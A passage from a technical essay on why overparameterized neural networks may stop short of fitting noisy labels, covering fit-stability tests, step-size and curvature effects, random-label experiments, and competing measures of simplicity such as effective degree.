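Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, propose another diagnostic, based on the angle between each example's downhill direction and the last layer's weights. They expect the average cosine to approach 1 on perfectly classifiable data, and note that it rarely does on noisy real data. But it need not approach 1 even in a linear model. With the two examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), the weights and the total downhill direction both tend to the direction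 (2, 1), while the individual cosines tend to 0.89 and 0.45.

### Does a network started at an exact fit stay there?

If a network fails to reach an exact fit, one can restart training from weights that fit the data exactly and check whether the fit stays exact. If it does, the exact fit is stable, and the original run must have been slow or stuck elsewhere. If it doesn't, the step size or some source of noise is pushing the network away from the exact fit.

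The network has to start close to the exact fit, not on it, because at zero squared error the gradient is zero for every batch and even an unstable fit would appear stable. The result also depends on which weights represent the function. In the network with output $aw$ and label 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit exactly. With half the squared error as the loss, the largest curvature is $a^2 + w^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. A step size of 0.03 puts the stability limit on curvature at about 67, so gradient descent stays near the first pair but moves away from the second. Instability at one set of weights therefore doesn't show that gradient descent can't reach the function with other weights.

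*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes an experiment of this kind. For one starting point, a network was trained on random labels and then on the true ones, reaching 100% training accuracy but only 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would have stayed there, but SGD that randomly changed labels with probability 0.2 reached a test accuracy within one point of the baseline.

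SGD can also reach a poor exact fit without starting at one. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) uses the training images, without their labels, to construct starting weights from which SGD converges to exact fits that generalize badly. SGD's usual tendency to find fits that generalize better therefore depends partly on ordinary random starting weights.

The test is harder to interpret in classification. With squared error, exact fits to noisy labels are sharp. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that the logistic loss behaves differently. For $n$ evenly spaced inputs with any labels, they construct a network that gives every training example an output of size $\gamma$ with the right sign, and whose largest curvature is at most of order

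$$(n^2\gamma + 1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

For $n = 100$, this is about 337 when $\gamma = 5$, 4.5 when $\gamma = 10$ and 0.0004 when $\gamma = 20$. An exact fit to noisy labels can therefore be stable at almost any step size, as long as the network is confident enough. The step size may still keep training from reaching such a fit, but a network that starts at a very confident exact fit would stay there.

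### Does the outcome change with the training settings?

The three explanations for stopping short predict different effects of the training settings. Smaller steps should let the network fit more noise only if large steps are the cause. Larger initial weights may free a network that early alignment has trapped. If the network is only slow, the result should depend on the total training time. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size, because very large steps also smoothed away part of the true pattern.

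Most changes to the training settings have more than one effect. Cutting the step size tenfold while keeping the number of steps fixed cuts the equivalent gradient-flow time tenfold, so a network that is learning slowly will look even more like one that is stuck. Larger initial weights weaken early alignment, but they also push the network toward the lazy regime. Switching to Adam changes both the speed of training and which solutions training favours.

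Measuring the curvature is a more direct way to check the effect of the step size. If the largest curvature is well below $2/\eta$ at the end of a full-batch run, large steps are probably not keeping the network at that solution. A value near $2/\eta$ is ambiguous, because Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch training typically reaches that level anyway.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová halved the step size, used larger batches, removed momentum and switched to Adam. In every case, the larger deep networks ended closer to their best test error than the small ones did, so the benign pattern doesn't depend on one optimizer. But this result about test error doesn't identify what selected the fit.

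### Does the network ever fit deliberately wrong labels?

An experimenter who adds random labels can track the training error on those examples separately. The network is leaving the noise unfitted if this error stays high. If the error falls to zero, the network has fitted the noise, and a good test error must have some other explanation. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's further tests on a residual network, the error on these examples reached zero in every condition with random labels, even when they made up 80% of the training set.

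Classifying every example correctly is a weaker condition than fitting every label exactly. An output of 0.2 for a label of 1 has the right sign but a squared error of 0.64. After 1,500 epochs, the networks trained with squared error had zero classification error on the training cars, but their training loss was still positive and falling, so they were not interpolating in the sense used for regression.

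The choice of examples is another confound. A network might recognize cars as a separate group and memorize their labels without disturbing what it has learned about cats and dogs. The version with randomly labelled cats and dogs guards against this. But about half of those labels are correct by chance, so even a network that ignores the noise matches about half of them.

### Different measures of simplicity

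Even when a run has clearly ended, whether the result counts as simple depends on the measure.

| Measure | What counts as simple | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | A linear model makes similar predictions | Similar predictions can come from a curved boundary |
| Frequency content | Mostly slow waves | Hard to measure with many inputs |
| Sensitivity | Small changes in output as the input changes | Grows with the size of the output |
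| Rank | Few independent directions in a weight matrix or linear map | Does not measure nonlinearity |
| Description length | A short program or file | Depends on the language and is hard to compute |
| Effective degree | Mostly low-degree polynomials between pairs of examples | Covers only the paths between examples |

On the interval from 0 to 1, the line $10x$ changes by a total of 10, while the ripple $0.1\sin(10\pi x)$ changes by a total of 2. The ripple is therefore simpler as measured by sensitivity, but the line is simpler as measured by linearity, frequency and polynomial degree. Rank can also conflict with other measures. A map that copies 100 inputs to 100 outputs has the highest possible rank, but it is linear and has a very short description.

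*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* introduced the effective degree in 2026 as a measure that works across architectures. It follows the network's output along a straight path between two examples and fits a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, $\sum_k c_k T_k$, in which larger $k$ means more oscillation. The effective degree, averaged over many paths, comes in two versions:

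$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_k k\,|c_k|, \qquad \mathrm{ED}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_k k\,|c_k|}{\sum_k |c_k|}$$

Even the effective degree and its normalized version can rank paths differently. A path with only $c_1 = 2$ is a straight line with an effective degree of 2 and a normalized effective degree of 1. A path with $c_1 = 0.2$ and $c_5 = 0.1$ has an effective degree of 0.7 and a normalized one of 2.3, so it is simpler than the line by the first measure and more complex by the second.

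Across 27 training configurations of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, networks with a higher effective degree tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sharpness, a measure of how quickly the loss rises around the final weights, correlated less strongly with the gap, and the length of the weight vector correlated negatively with it. In versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that were trained further on ImageNet with blended images, effective degree still rose with the gap, but sharpness fell. For each measure, the paper reports the variant that correlated best, so the results look somewhat better than they would if the variant had been chosen in advance. The gap is also an imperfect standard, because a network that has learned almost nothing has a small gap.

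*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* compared two measures of simplicity bias on CLIP in 2025. The older measure tracks how much the output changes along a path between two images. The newer one changes only the low or only the high frequencies in an image, and divides the sensitivity to low frequencies by the sensitivity to high ones. Making the activation functions of a ResNet-50 version smoother left the older measure between 0.31 and 0.32 but raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. The ratio rose because sensitivity to high frequencies fell sharply while sensitivity to low frequencies barely fell.

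The two measures also gave different results when comparing architectures. A transformer version, ViT-B/16, scored almost the same as the ResNet-50 on the older measure (0.32 against 0.31), but its ratio was twice as high (3.18 against 1.59). The ratio followed the expected trend more consistently than the older measure, although it fell at one point in a larger ResNet. But a measure should also test the expectation that smoother units make a network simpler.

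Network versions that were simpler by this ratio were more accurate on images unlike the training data and against attacks designed for a different network. But the more complex versions were more robust to attacks designed for the network being attacked.

### A worked example

The following design is inferred from these results, not taken from a published protocol. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has 10,000 neurons and trains on 4,000 examples with five inputs each. The labels follow a linear rule plus noise of variance 0.09. After 8 million SGD steps of size 0.01, the mean squared training error has levelled off at 0.089. The network is large enough to fit every example, so it may have found a stable simple solution, it may be fitting the noise very slowly, or its steps may be too large for it to settle at an exact fit.

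Because the experimenter generated the noise, they can easily measure the network's response to it. They subtract the true value from each training prediction, then fit a line through zero to these differences as a function of the label noise. The slope is 1 if the network fits the noisy labels exactly, and about $d/n = 5/4{,}000 = 0.00125$ for OLS. The slope distinguishes fitting the noise from learning the true rule better, which the training loss alone cannot do.

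| Change to the run | Stable simple solution | Slow fitting | Step-size barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million steps of size 0.01 | Same plateau | Loss falls and noise response rises | Same plateau, with fluctuations |
| 80 million steps of size 0.001 | Same plateau | Same plateau | Loss falls and noise response rises |
| Start near an exact fit, step size 0.01 | Stays near it | Stays near it | Moves away |
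| Larger initial weights, step size 0.01 | May fit every example | May fit sooner | Still cannot settle at an exact fit |
| Smaller training sets | Exact fits stop above some size | Fitting time grows predictably | Exact fits need smaller steps as the set grows |

The first two changes are most informative when compared. Both use 80 million steps, but the run with smaller steps covers only as much gradient-flow time as the original run. If the loss falls only in the longer run, that suggests slow fitting, and if it falls only with smaller steps, that suggests a step-size barrier. If neither run changes the result, a stable simple solution is the best explanation, though extremely slow fitting remains possible. Boursier and Flammarion tried a smaller step size and saw no change.

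If the network seems stable, adding neurons can test whether early alignment is the cause. On the V-shaped data, for example, a small new neuron active only on the right-hand point, where the remaining error is 0.3, would grow at a rate of $0.3 \times 0.9 / 3 = 0.09$ and lower the loss. Starting from a size of 0.0001, it would take roughly 100 units of time to reach order 1. If adding a few neurons with random directions restarts learning, the original network was probably stuck because it lacked neurons in the directions it needed. If learning doesn't restart, some other mechanism is keeping the network stuck.

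The explanations can also combine. Smaller steps might get the network past a barrier, but it might then stop at a local minimum with a slightly lower loss. A few neurons that aligned late might keep fitting individual examples while the rest of the network stays at the simple solution. A tiny fall in the loss therefore shouldn't count as slow fitting unless the noise response keeps rising.

A training loss near 0.09 doesn't prove that the network has found the linear rule. The network could fit some of the noise and miss part of the rule, with the two effects canceling in the training loss. Comparing its predictions with those of OLS on new inputs would show whether it has found the rule.
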